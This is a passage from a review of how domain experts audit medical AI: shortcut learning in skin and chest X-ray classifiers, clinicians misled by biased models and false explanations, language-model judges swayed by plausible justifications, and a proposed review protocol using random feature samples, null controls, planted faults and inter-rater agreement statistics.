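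DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that dermatologists may overlook patterns that only a machine would use. Both experts could miss a very subtle change to an image that has a large effect on a classifier. The audit also provides little evidence about features that were rare in the images, such as patches stuck to the skin.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Three of the same researchers had earlier found faults in networks that diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, several groups trained such networks on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the sources, such as the style of the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks using 408 positive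 X-rays collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. They also assembled a second dataset that they expected to contain fewer shortcuts, with positive and negative images all from one region of Spain.

Ordinary testing gave the first sign of a problem. Networks trained on either dataset did almost perfectly on new images from the same dataset and much worse on images from the other. DeGrave and colleagues measured a fall in score from 0.992 to 0.76 for networks trained on one dataset and from 0.995 to 0.70 for those trained on the other. Simpler networks had the same problem. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so differences in how the datasets defined a case didn't explain it.

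Inspection identified the shortcuts. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. Generators trained to turn COVID-negative X-rays into COVID-positive ones changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but they often changed the markers too. According to a Physics World news article, two medical students who were also working towards doctorates in computer science carried out the audit. They compared the results with what radiologists look for, rather than asking a panel of radiologists to judge them.

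They also tested their conclusion by editing the X-rays, so it doesn't rest on medical opinion alone. In one test, they replaced the side marker on a negative X-ray with one from a positive X-ray. The network's estimate of the chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, also raised the estimate. These tests avoid the main weakness of heatmaps, which can look convincing whatever the network has learned.

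A network that relied only on markers would fail in a new hospital with different markers, so testing it there would expose the fault. Other shortcuts can still work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front. If infected patients in both places were more often men, or more often had one kind of X-ray, a network could use that pattern and still pass the outside test. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease, even though the scores on outside images were well above guessing. This finding is the best argument in these studies for inspecting a network as well as testing it.

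The researchers' computer science school at the University of Washington reported that several hospitals had already deployed a similar network, COVID-Net (Allen School, 2021). It was unclear whether the hospitals used it to treat patients or only for research.

Similar shortcuts have been found in networks for other diseases. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites skin classifiers that relied on doctors' pen marks, and networks that detected a collapsed lung from the chest drain doctors insert to treat it. In the paper's own experiments on two large collections of X-rays, networks did worse when the researchers excluded images with drains. A radiologist would see at once why a network that recognises only patients who already have a drain is useless for diagnosis.

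### Asking experts about features

The skin and X-ray audits showed which properties of an image affect a network's answer, but they didn't identify the features or circuits inside the network that link the two. Recent studies have tried to identify these with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few features at a time. Experts have played a much smaller part in these studies.

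In *Explanations that Transfer*, one of the few studies that did consult experts, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) examined networks that search medical literature for passages relevant to a question. They trained autoencoders on the networks' numerical representations of the texts, and a language model described each feature the autoencoders learned. Five medical experts then read a feature's description and a passage, and rated from 1 to 4 how likely the feature was to be active on that passage. Their average rating was right for 27 of the 30 passages. With so few passages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

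Bouchacourt and Brison drew the features at random from the 60 that an automated test had scored as most interpretable, so they were not typical. The autoencoder they describe most fully has 3,072 features, so 60 would be about 2% of them. The automated test suggests that the rest are harder to predict. In that test, a language model used the same kind of description to predict whether features would be active. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with actual activity, compared with 0.81 for the experts on their selected features. The language model was small and may have been a worse judge, so the gap doesn't show how well experts would have done on the other features.

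The experts made three mistakes, all on passages where the feature was active and they didn't expect it to be. The description was too narrow to cover these passages. An expert who relied on it would miss some of what the feature responds to, possibly including an undesirable cue.

The experts checked whether the descriptions were accurate, not whether the network used its features sensibly. In one example from the same study, someone asks which laboratory tests newborn babies need while taking retinoids, a type of drug. The system ranks a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer twenty-third. The features for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance all favour the wrong passage because it repeats those words. Only the feature for infant health favours the right one, and the other three outweigh it. A doctor would approve of all four features, so the fault lies in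 how the system combines them. Bouchacourt and Brison could explain the fault because they started from a search that had gone wrong.

Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope, have also named selected features of a large pathology network to audit it, in a project called PICASSO. Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026), who mention this earlier project in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, point out that such expert review is slow and gives no way to rank networks, and they replaced it with a measurement.

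Vilars and colleagues used slices of tissue for which laboratories had recorded which genes were active at each point. Each cell type has its own marker genes, so these records show where each type is. For each of 52 cell types, they looked for a group of features in the network that was active in the same places. They scored each group by the correlation between where its features were active and where the cells were, minus a penalty if the features also followed other cell types. Eight networks trained on pathology images scored between 0.299 and 0.371 on average, and three trained on ordinary photographs scored between 0.214 and 0.232.

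Gene activity is a better standard than a pathologist's impression because a person's expectations can't change it, but it is narrow. Of the 52 cell types, 31 are immune cells, and the researchers couldn't include liver cells because the recordings lacked the necessary genes. A good score shows that a network represents a type of cell, but not that it uses this information to make a diagnosis. The measurement also can't detect features unrelated to cells, such as one for the brand of scanner.

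Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, searched for those features in a network that analyses prostate tissue. They used images of 8,141 samples, each scanned by two different scanners. Since both images show the same tissue, a feature that helps to tell the two sets apart must depend at least partly on the scanner. The researchers switched off the features that best distinguished the sets, then trained a simple classifier on the remaining ones to predict whether a patient's cancer would return within five years. After training on one scanner's images, the classifier did better on images from other sources than it had with the scanner features included. This is practical evidence that those features were harmful, and the researchers got it without asking anyone whether the features made sense. However, all the images came from one internal collection, so the study covers changes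 of scanner and tissue preparation but not a move to another hospital.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) studied CT and MRI scans from ten institutions and set aside the data from three for testing. They had one AI model describe features and another pick the right description from five. The second model was right for 70 of the 100 most coherent features in one network and 83 in the other, when guessing would give 20. The researchers also trained autoencoders on a network with random weights, and its features were far less useful for recognising anatomy. But they left this network out of the description test, so we can't tell whether meaningless features would also score well. The scans contained no disease, so the study can't show whether features for tumours or fractures make sense. Wesp and colleagues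 call evaluation by experts "a key next step".

### Finding a fault and finding none

If a developer claims that a network doesn't rely on the markers printed on an X-ray, one well-controlled swap of markers can refute the claim, whatever other evidence supports it. A radiologist's approval of 50 of the network's features wouldn't establish the broader claim that it relies on nothing improper, because the next feature might respond to the markers.

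An expert can be misled by a partial list of the features a classifier uses. A dermatologist who learned only that the skin classifiers respond to dark pigment, several colours and irregular pigment networks would have had good reason to approve of them, but they also responded to the lighting. In the X-ray study, a radiologist who saw only the heatmaps that highlighted the lungs might have been satisfied too.

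An audit can also miss faults that its tools are bad at showing. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to detect one kind of shortcut. In COVIDx, a widely used public dataset, they detected differences in sharpness and contrast between infected and uninfected patients' X-rays. Such differences affect the whole image, so a heatmap, which marks places, is unlikely to reveal them. The same networks detected no such differences in three datasets that medical professionals had put together, though those datasets could still contain other shortcuts.

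Repairing a known fault doesn't show that a network has no others, either. In another talk, *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) asked what other bad patterns a neural network might contain that the rules hadn't revealed, even if someone removed the asthma problem. Researchers on the original project didn't notice the patterns for chest pain and lung disease, which suggests that the worry was justified.

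An expert's disapproval of a cue doesn't refute anything until someone shows that the network depends on the cue and that the cue is misleading. No guideline for diagnosing melanoma lists brown spots on the surrounding skin, but they can indicate years of sun exposure, which raises the risk. A confirmed dependence may also be too weak to matter. If pinker lighting changed a classifier's diagnosis of one lesion in a million, that would refute the claim that the classifier ignores lighting, but not the claim that it is accurate enough to use.

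These studies show that people who know a task can find real faults, especially when they can test their suspicions with experiments. The studies don't show how many faults those people missed, because nobody knew how many there were. Measuring that requires networks whose faults the researchers already know.

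## How often do experts miss a fault or accept a meaningless explanation?

Researchers can measure how often experts are misled only if the researchers already know the right answer. Several groups have set up such cases by deliberately giving people wrong AI advice or explanations. Most of these experiments asked clinicians to diagnose or treat a patient with an AI's help, which is a different task from auditing the AI.

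### A trial of biased models

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model.

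In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause of acute respiratory failure in nine patients. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians had no AI help with the first two cases, saw an AI's predictions for the next six, and got advice from a hypothetical colleague on the last. Three of the six AI cases used a standard model and three used deliberately biased ones. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

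The researchers trained one biased model to predict age, then presented it as a pneumonia model. It rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, well away from the lungs.

| What the clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model, no heatmap | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% |
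| Biased model, no heatmap | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that patients didn't have. The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, which is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps could have slightly lowered accuracy or recovered nearly two-thirds of the loss, but they are very unlikely to have recovered all of it.

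Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faulty heatmaps to be obvious and expected participants to notice them. But these figures measure the clinicians' diagnoses, not what they thought of the heatmaps, so some may have noticed that a heatmap was odd and followed the prediction anyway.

### Shuffled explanations and corrected ones

The heatmaps in the trial were evidence of a real fault, whereas *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested false explanations. The team had built a network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its explanations list the factors that most affected a dose, such as a recent blood sugar reading, and how much each one raised or lowered it.

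Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases on their own, then with the network's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and its explanation. Their average error, measured against doses recommended by a panel of three specialists, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The clinicians' confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then to 8.49 on a ten-point scale.

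For ten cases, the researchers made false explanations by shuffling which effect went with which factor. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to describe a rare but plausible situation. The researchers did not tell the clinicians that these explanations were false. The benefit of having an explanation shrank and in some cases reversed, and less experienced clinicians were particularly vulnerable.

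The content of the explanations therefore made a difference, but this doesn't show how often the clinicians believed the false ones, because He and colleagues combined accuracy and confidence into a single score. A clinician who spotted the nonsense and became less confident would presumably lose points, as would one who believed it and chose a worse dose. The result is also only suggestive because there were just ten cases.

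Another part of the study is more worrying for anyone who relies on experts' approval. Doctors had reviewed early versions of the explanations, and engineers turned the doctors' objections into constraints on the method that produces the explanations. In one example, a patient's insulin before lunch had fallen from 6 units to 3, and blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this combination counted toward lowering the next dose, which makes no medical sense. With the constraints added, it counted toward raising the dose.

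Three endocrinologists then compared the two versions on 40 cases without knowing which was which. They judged 52.5% of items fully correct in the original version and 74.3% in the corrected one. The constraints changed only the explanations, not the dosing network. If that combination really did lower the network's insulin dose, the original explanation had exposed a dangerous fault and the correction hid it. The endocrinologists' ratings can't show which version is faithful to the network.

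### Experts who catch bad advice

Clinicians did much better in a simulated intensive-care ward with a mannequin. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 doctors to treat six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had invented these recommendations, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor. One unsafe recommendation was to increase the drug sharply for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

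The doctors were asked whether they would stop the AI's dose if it were about to be given automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations. When the "nurse" argued with them from a script, they changed their dose only 5% of the time.

The study's conditions were favourable for catching errors. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and they had committed to a dose before seeing the AI's. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that, because the doses were extreme, the study may overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice.

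The explanations probably had little to do with this success. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. Their gaze settled on the AI's screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones, but almost all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. They looked at each of the four explanations about 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. The explanations were also identical for safe and unsafe advice about the same patient, so they could hardly have helped the doctors tell which advice was unsafe. The doctors seem to have caught the bad doses because they already knew roughly what the right dose was.

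Experts who know the task may still miss an error when it is less extreme. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

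### Lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's answer. In the first of its two main experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of the photographs. Some people saw only its answer and how confident it was, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model.

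| What came with the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Because the AI was usually right, these explanations also produced the largest overall improvement, 7.7 points. An explanation can therefore improve people's decisions on average while making them worse at noticing errors, which is an auditor's job.

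Most of the wrong explanations were based on real criteria for melanoma, such as asymmetry and irregular borders, but the moles met those criteria only partly or unclearly. A reader without medical training is unlikely to notice this.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed photographs showing a much wider range of skin conditions. Wrong AI answers hardly affected them, whatever the explanation. Xu and colleagues call the physicians resilient, but without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence. The students did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which suggests that expertise protects people to some extent, though not that physicians can't be misled.

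### When the judge is a language model

Explanations can also mislead language models, which often stand in for people in scoring descriptions of features.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, judge a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. The models estimated which of four ranges each forecast's error fell in. They were right 45.0% of the time with no written explanation, 47.9% with the real explanation and 45.8% with one written for a different week. These differences are well within chance. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the mismatched one, although the rise for mismatched explanations narrowly missed statistical significance.

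In another test, Lukassen and colleagues distorted the data given to the forecasting program, so that past electricity use was far too low for winter or too high for summer. The judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they had no written explanation, but only 15% when they had one. The explanations were meant to describe how the program had used the distorted data, and they presented that data as normal. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the program and still make judges less likely to notice a fault.

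In a larger study from October 2026, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in 14 AI models that judged answers to questions about medical scans, charts and other images. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers presented without an explanation, but only 29.7% of the same answers presented with a plausible justification. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain ones.

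With explanations, the judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. The gap between their rejection rates for wrong and correct answers, which reflects how well they told the two apart, hardly changed (19 points without explanations and 17 with them). The judges had mainly become more willing to accept answers. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the problem. But two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

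The two studies had different results for mismatched explanations. In the October study, all 14 judges became more likely to reject an answer when its explanation belonged to a different image. The results may differ because reasoning about another image is obviously out of place, whereas an explanation of another week's electricity use mentions the same factors and sounds similar. If so, judges can catch an explanation about the wrong subject but miss one with the wrong details, which is the kind an auditor is more likely to see.

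### Why people accept a bad explanation

One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to agree with a confident output. The experiments isolate this cause best. In the *JAMA* trial, the biased predictions misled participants even without an explanation. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) also compared advice with and without explanations, among 86 intensive-care doctors. An AI's recommendation shifted the doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and a recommendation with an explanation shifted them by 85. The doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice.

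Confirmation bias is harder to isolate. Someone who has read that a mole has an irregular border may look for irregularity and find it. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* lists this among the risks of explanations. Xu and colleagues came closest to testing it, by varying whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. They measured the share of participants who got no cases right when the AI was wrong. Among physicians given written explanations, seeing the AI's answer first raised this share by 19 percentage points.

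That measure works poorly for the physicians, however. With 11.5% accuracy and two or three such cases each, about three-quarters of them would get every one wrong even if they ignored the AI. The order made no difference to final accuracy in either group. Even a clear effect of order wouldn't distinguish confirmation bias from deference to the AI, since both would be stronger in people who saw its answer first.

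Clinicians may also not know what a display means. To learn anything from highlighted bones, a clinician has to realise that the model might be estimating the patient's age. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the clinicians in the trial didn't know that AI could be biased by patients' demographics. This is a likely cause of missed faults, but the trial didn't compare clinicians trained to read heatmaps with untrained ones.

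The last possible explanation is time pressure. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI that supports clinical decisions, lists it among the main causes of automation bias, and an editorial published with the trial warned that it would make such errors worse in practice. Neither the trial nor the intensive-care study varied how much time people had. But the intensive-care doctors were under no time pressure and still let 17% of extreme doses through, so time pressure can't be the whole explanation.

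### From clinicians to auditors

An auditor has several advantages over the clinicians in the trial. A clinician who sees one heatmap centred on the collarbone may take it for a glitch and go back to the patient, but an auditor who sees a hundred from the same model would find the pattern hard to miss. Auditors are also looking for faults, and they can ask for experiments, such as the edited X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues used to confirm that COVID-19 networks relied on shortcuts.

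Auditors can also work without seeing the network's answer, as the dermatologists who audited the skin cancer classifiers did. This removes the cause of error best supported by evidence, which is the tendency to agree with the network.

The type of display may also matter. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several, explanations based on similar examples or named concepts were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the AI. The evidence of better decisions was less clear for heatmaps and similar displays. Auditors who work with named features might therefore do better than the heatmap results suggest, though Ud Din and colleagues call this whole body of research "methodologically fragile".

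However, auditors lack an important advantage that the intensive-care doctors had. The doctors caught dangerous doses because they could compare the AI's dose with their own. A radiologist has no similar way to check whether a network really has the feature a researcher describes. On that question, the radiologist is in much the same position as the lay people who read fluent explanations of moles.

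The exact error rates in these studies therefore shouldn't be used to conclude that auditors miss 17% of faults or do no better than chance. But the studies do give reason to doubt experts' judgment in audits, because experts often fail to act on evidence of a fault that researchers considered obvious, and their confidence can rise without a matching gain in accuracy. A developer who relies on experts' approval should have to show that their experts do better.

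To measure this directly, researchers would need to give domain experts a mixture of sound and faulty networks with similar scores on ordinary tests, so that the experts couldn't use the scores to spot the faults. Audits of language models with planted faults come closer to this than the clinical studies do. The experts should have to name the fault they suspect, because a vague sense that something is wrong could be right by luck. Researchers should also report missed faults and false alarms separately, because overall accuracy can hide a shift towards approval, as it did with the AI judges.

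The explanations need to vary too. Nagendran and colleagues suggest combining safe and unsafe advice with good, poor and absent explanations, which gives six conditions. A study of audits could similarly use sound and faulty networks, each with a real explanation, a false one or none. To separate the causes of experts' errors, researchers could also randomly decide which experts learn the network's test score, which get training in the display, and which have a time limit.

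Such a study would take a lot of expert time. By the same arithmetic as for testing networks, showing with 95% confidence that an expert misses fewer than one fault in ten would require the expert to examine about 30 faulty networks without a miss. Measuring false alarms would require a similar number of sound networks. The skin cancer audit took each dermatologist roughly five hours per classifier, and at that rate one expert would need about 300 hours for 60 networks. Several experts could share the work, but the result would then describe the group rather than any one expert.

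## How can the judgement be made rigorous?

Such a study would measure how well experts judge networks in general. A developer with one network to approve also needs a procedure for reviewing it, and current guidance doesn't provide one. But researchers have tried most of the necessary parts separately, so they can be combined into a procedure. Suppose a hospital wants radiologists to review a network that finds tumours in scans, and a researcher has extracted 10,000 features from it with a sparse autoencoder.

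### Before anyone looks

The radiologists first write down what the network should rely on, such as the shape and borders of a lesion, and what it must not rely on, such as a hospital's stamp or the brand of scanner. They decide what would count as a failure, such as a forbidden cue changing more than one diagnosis in 1,000. If they wait until they have seen the features, they can find a reason for almost any of them, as clinicians probably could have for most inputs to the ventilator network. *Reproducibility* (2025) warns that forming a hypothesis after seeing the data can lead to overconfidence and false positives.

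The radiologists' list has to allow for unfamiliar but valid methods, like the modular addition network's use of angles. They can do this by listing quantities instead of procedures, and by stating in advance what evidence would persuade them to accept an unlisted quantity.

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied whether small language models keep a rule they have learned, such as using "she" after a girl's name. They fixed their measurements, thresholds and predictions before reading the data, and reported failed predictions as failures. They counted a rule as surviving only if the model's final accuracy was above 0.8. Without that fixed threshold, they could have counted a training run that ended at 0.770 either way. They also allowed a verdict of "unscoreable" when a measurement failed its own checks. Radiologists need that option too, for when they can't follow a feature's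 description.

The same study gives a reason to record exactly which version of a network the experts reviewed. In one run, the model followed the pronoun rule on 94% of test items after 925 training steps and on almost none after 3,500, even though the training data still contained the evidence for the rule. Experts who had approved the earlier version could not have relied on that judgement for the later one.

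Researchers who fix their analysis in advance can get results they don't want. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of autoencoder features in the language model Gemma, set its decision rule beforehand and got the opposite of the result it was meant to support. But a researcher can still try many analyses privately and register only the one that worked. To discourage this, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that researchers disclose their pilot tests. In a network review, the researcher would have to report how many autoencoders they trained and how many layers they looked at before choosing the features to show.

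### Choosing what the experts see

The radiologists can't examine all 10,000 features, so the researcher should give them a random sample. If they examine 100 random features and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the full list is unsuitable, which could still be about 300 features. If the researcher had picked only from the clearest features, as Bouchacourt and Brison did, the radiologists could conclude nothing about the rest.

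A random sample will probably miss a rare hazard, so the review also needs a targeted search for each forbidden cue. For example, comparing two scanners exposed scanner-dependent features in prostate images. Reviewers should report the two sets of results separately because the targeted search deliberately looks for problems.

The judgement also depends on which example images are shown with each feature. Researchers often show images that activate the feature above some threshold. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that for a rare feature, most of these images will be only just above the threshold. A small change in the threshold can then replace many of them and make the feature seem to mean something else. They support this with mathematics and a simple artificial example, so it is unclear how often it happens in practice.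 Showing images from the feature's whole range of activity, including some that don't activate it, is an easy precaution.

The radiologists should judge each feature without knowing the network's diagnoses, its test score or one another's verdicts, much as the dermatologists did when they audited the skin cancer classifiers. The researcher who names the features should not see the radiologists' list, because someone who knows it includes "irregular border" might give that name to a feature that responds to any dark edge.

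### Null controls and planted faults

The material should include null controls and planted faults to test the judges. A null control is material with nothing to find, such as a feature from a network with random weights. A planted fault is a flaw that researchers have trained into a network, such as reliance on a stamp on the image. The judges see this material mixed in with the rest, and the share of it they accept as sensible is their false approval rate. If radiologists approve 90% of the real features and 85% of the null controls, their approval barely distinguishes the two.

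Researchers already test heatmaps, probes and other tools on random networks. A review protocol would give the same kind of material to people.

Controls that are too easy will make the judges look better than they are. An expert could learn to recognise the single-word features typical of random language models and still miss a subtler failure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests harder controls, such as networks with only one random block of weights, or versions saved partway through training. Reviewers can also pair a real feature with the description of a similar one.

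Controls made from single features take little work to produce. If the judges reject all 60 of them, the reviewers can be 95% confident that the false approval rate for that kind of control is below 5%. Planted faults take much more work, because someone has to train a network for each one. They also resemble real faults only to the extent that the people who planted them guessed correctly what real faults look like.

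### Predicting and intervening

A radiologist who understands a feature should be able to predict whether it will be active on a new scan. Running the network on that scan shows whether the prediction was right, so this part of the review doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of language-model features in a similar way. For each description, a language model wrote some texts that should activate the feature and some closely related texts that should not. The description passed only if the feature behaved as predicted on at least 80% of the texts in each group. A description that is too broad fails on the texts that should activate the feature. If a feature responds only to names of drugs, for instance, the description "medical terms" could lead the language model to write a text about surgery, which wouldn't activate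 the feature. A description that is too narrow fails on the closely related texts. For the same feature, "names of antibiotics" would fail on a text that names a painkiller, because the feature would respond to that too.

Descriptions had to pass two other tests. One checked whether they correctly identified the words that became more likely when the researchers increased the feature's activity. The other checked whether they explained how the feature's inputs and effects were related. Only 8% of the first drafts for 250 features passed all three tests. After an AI agent revised them in up to ten rounds, 80% passed. Experts who saw only the first drafts would mostly have been judging wrong or incomplete descriptions.

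The intervention matters because a feature's effect can differ from what activates it. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that responds to words about cats but makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Among features with reliable descriptions of both their inputs and their effects, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%. This figure is rough, because a language model did the sorting, and two researchers who sorted a sample of 40 features using the same categories agreed on only 70% of them. Still, it suggests that an expert who approves of what activates a feature often knows little about what the feature does.

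Intervening on one part at a time can also make an irrelevant cue look important. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example with three parts, whose combined output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Suppose one part carries information about the lesion and the other two carry the same information about the stamp. The two stamp signals cancel out, so the stamp has no effect on the output, and switching off both signals changes nothing. But if a researcher switches off only one of them, the output changes whenever there is a stamp, so the network seems to rely on the stamp.

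Throughout the review, someone should record every disagreement and every defeater, a reason that, if true, would undermine a step in the safety case. If one radiologist in three rejects a feature because it seems to be active mainly on scans from one clinic, a majority vote would discard that objection, which may be the review's most useful finding. Recording the objection as a defeater keeps it open until an experiment settles it.

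### What agreement shows

Reviewers often report how often their experts agreed, but a high figure can be misleading. Suppose two experts each approve 90 of 100 features and give the same verdict on 86:

| | Second expert approves | Second expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First expert approves | 83 | 7 |
| First expert rejects | 7 | 3 |

If each had approved 90% of the features at random, both would have approved 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both would have rejected 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They would have agreed on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

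κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These two experts both accept most features but hardly agree on which to reject. Each rejected ten, and only three of those were the same. The kappa estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly −0.16 to 0.60.

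Kappa depends on how many features the experts approve. If each expert had approved 50 of the 100 features and they had still agreed on 86, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.72. A reviewer should therefore publish the whole table rather than kappa alone.

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues reported much better agreement. Two researchers rated the plausibility of explanations for 40 features, without seeing each other's ratings or the automated scores. They agreed on whether to pass 37 of them, which gave a kappa of 0.83. The researchers had chosen features with low, middle and high automated scores, so the sample included plenty of poor explanations as well as good ones. These figures imply that the two would have agreed only about 57% of the time by chance. In a review where nearly everything seemed acceptable, chance agreement would be higher, so kappa would probably be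 lower.

Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't show that the verdicts were right. Both raters co-wrote the study, had similar training and saw the same evidence, so they could easily have made the same mistakes. They were also rating plausibility. If a researcher describes a scanner artefact as an irregular border, two radiologists who read that description will both approve it. Low agreement does show that at least one expert is unreliable or that the instructions are unclear. Reviewers need the controls, predictions and interventions to find out whether experts who agree are also correct.

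### Weighting and combining experts

When experts disagree, the reviewers have to combine their judgements. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Each expert answers these calibration questions, which come from their own field, alongside the real ones. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

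The method scores experts on their calibration, meaning whether the true values fall inside and outside their ranges as often as they should, and on how narrow those ranges are. On 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the true values, and an expert whose ranges contain only 10 is badly overconfident. Narrowness counts because anyone can capture the true values by giving very wide ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration is too poor get no weight.

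Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, reviewed 33 studies that used the method. They set the experts' weights using most of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting by performance scored better than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, which contained the true values somewhat less often than those from equal weighting. This is reasonably good evidence, although Cooke invented the method and the tests used calibration questions rather than the questions the studies were meant to answer.

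Delphi methods, which began at the RAND Corporation, change how experts communicate. Each expert answers anonymously, sees a summary of the group's answers and often the reasons for them, and then answers again, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to dominate. In a 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups did better than simply combining individual answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties, but had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Since the procedure encourages people to move towards the group, reviewers should calculate kappa from the first round only.

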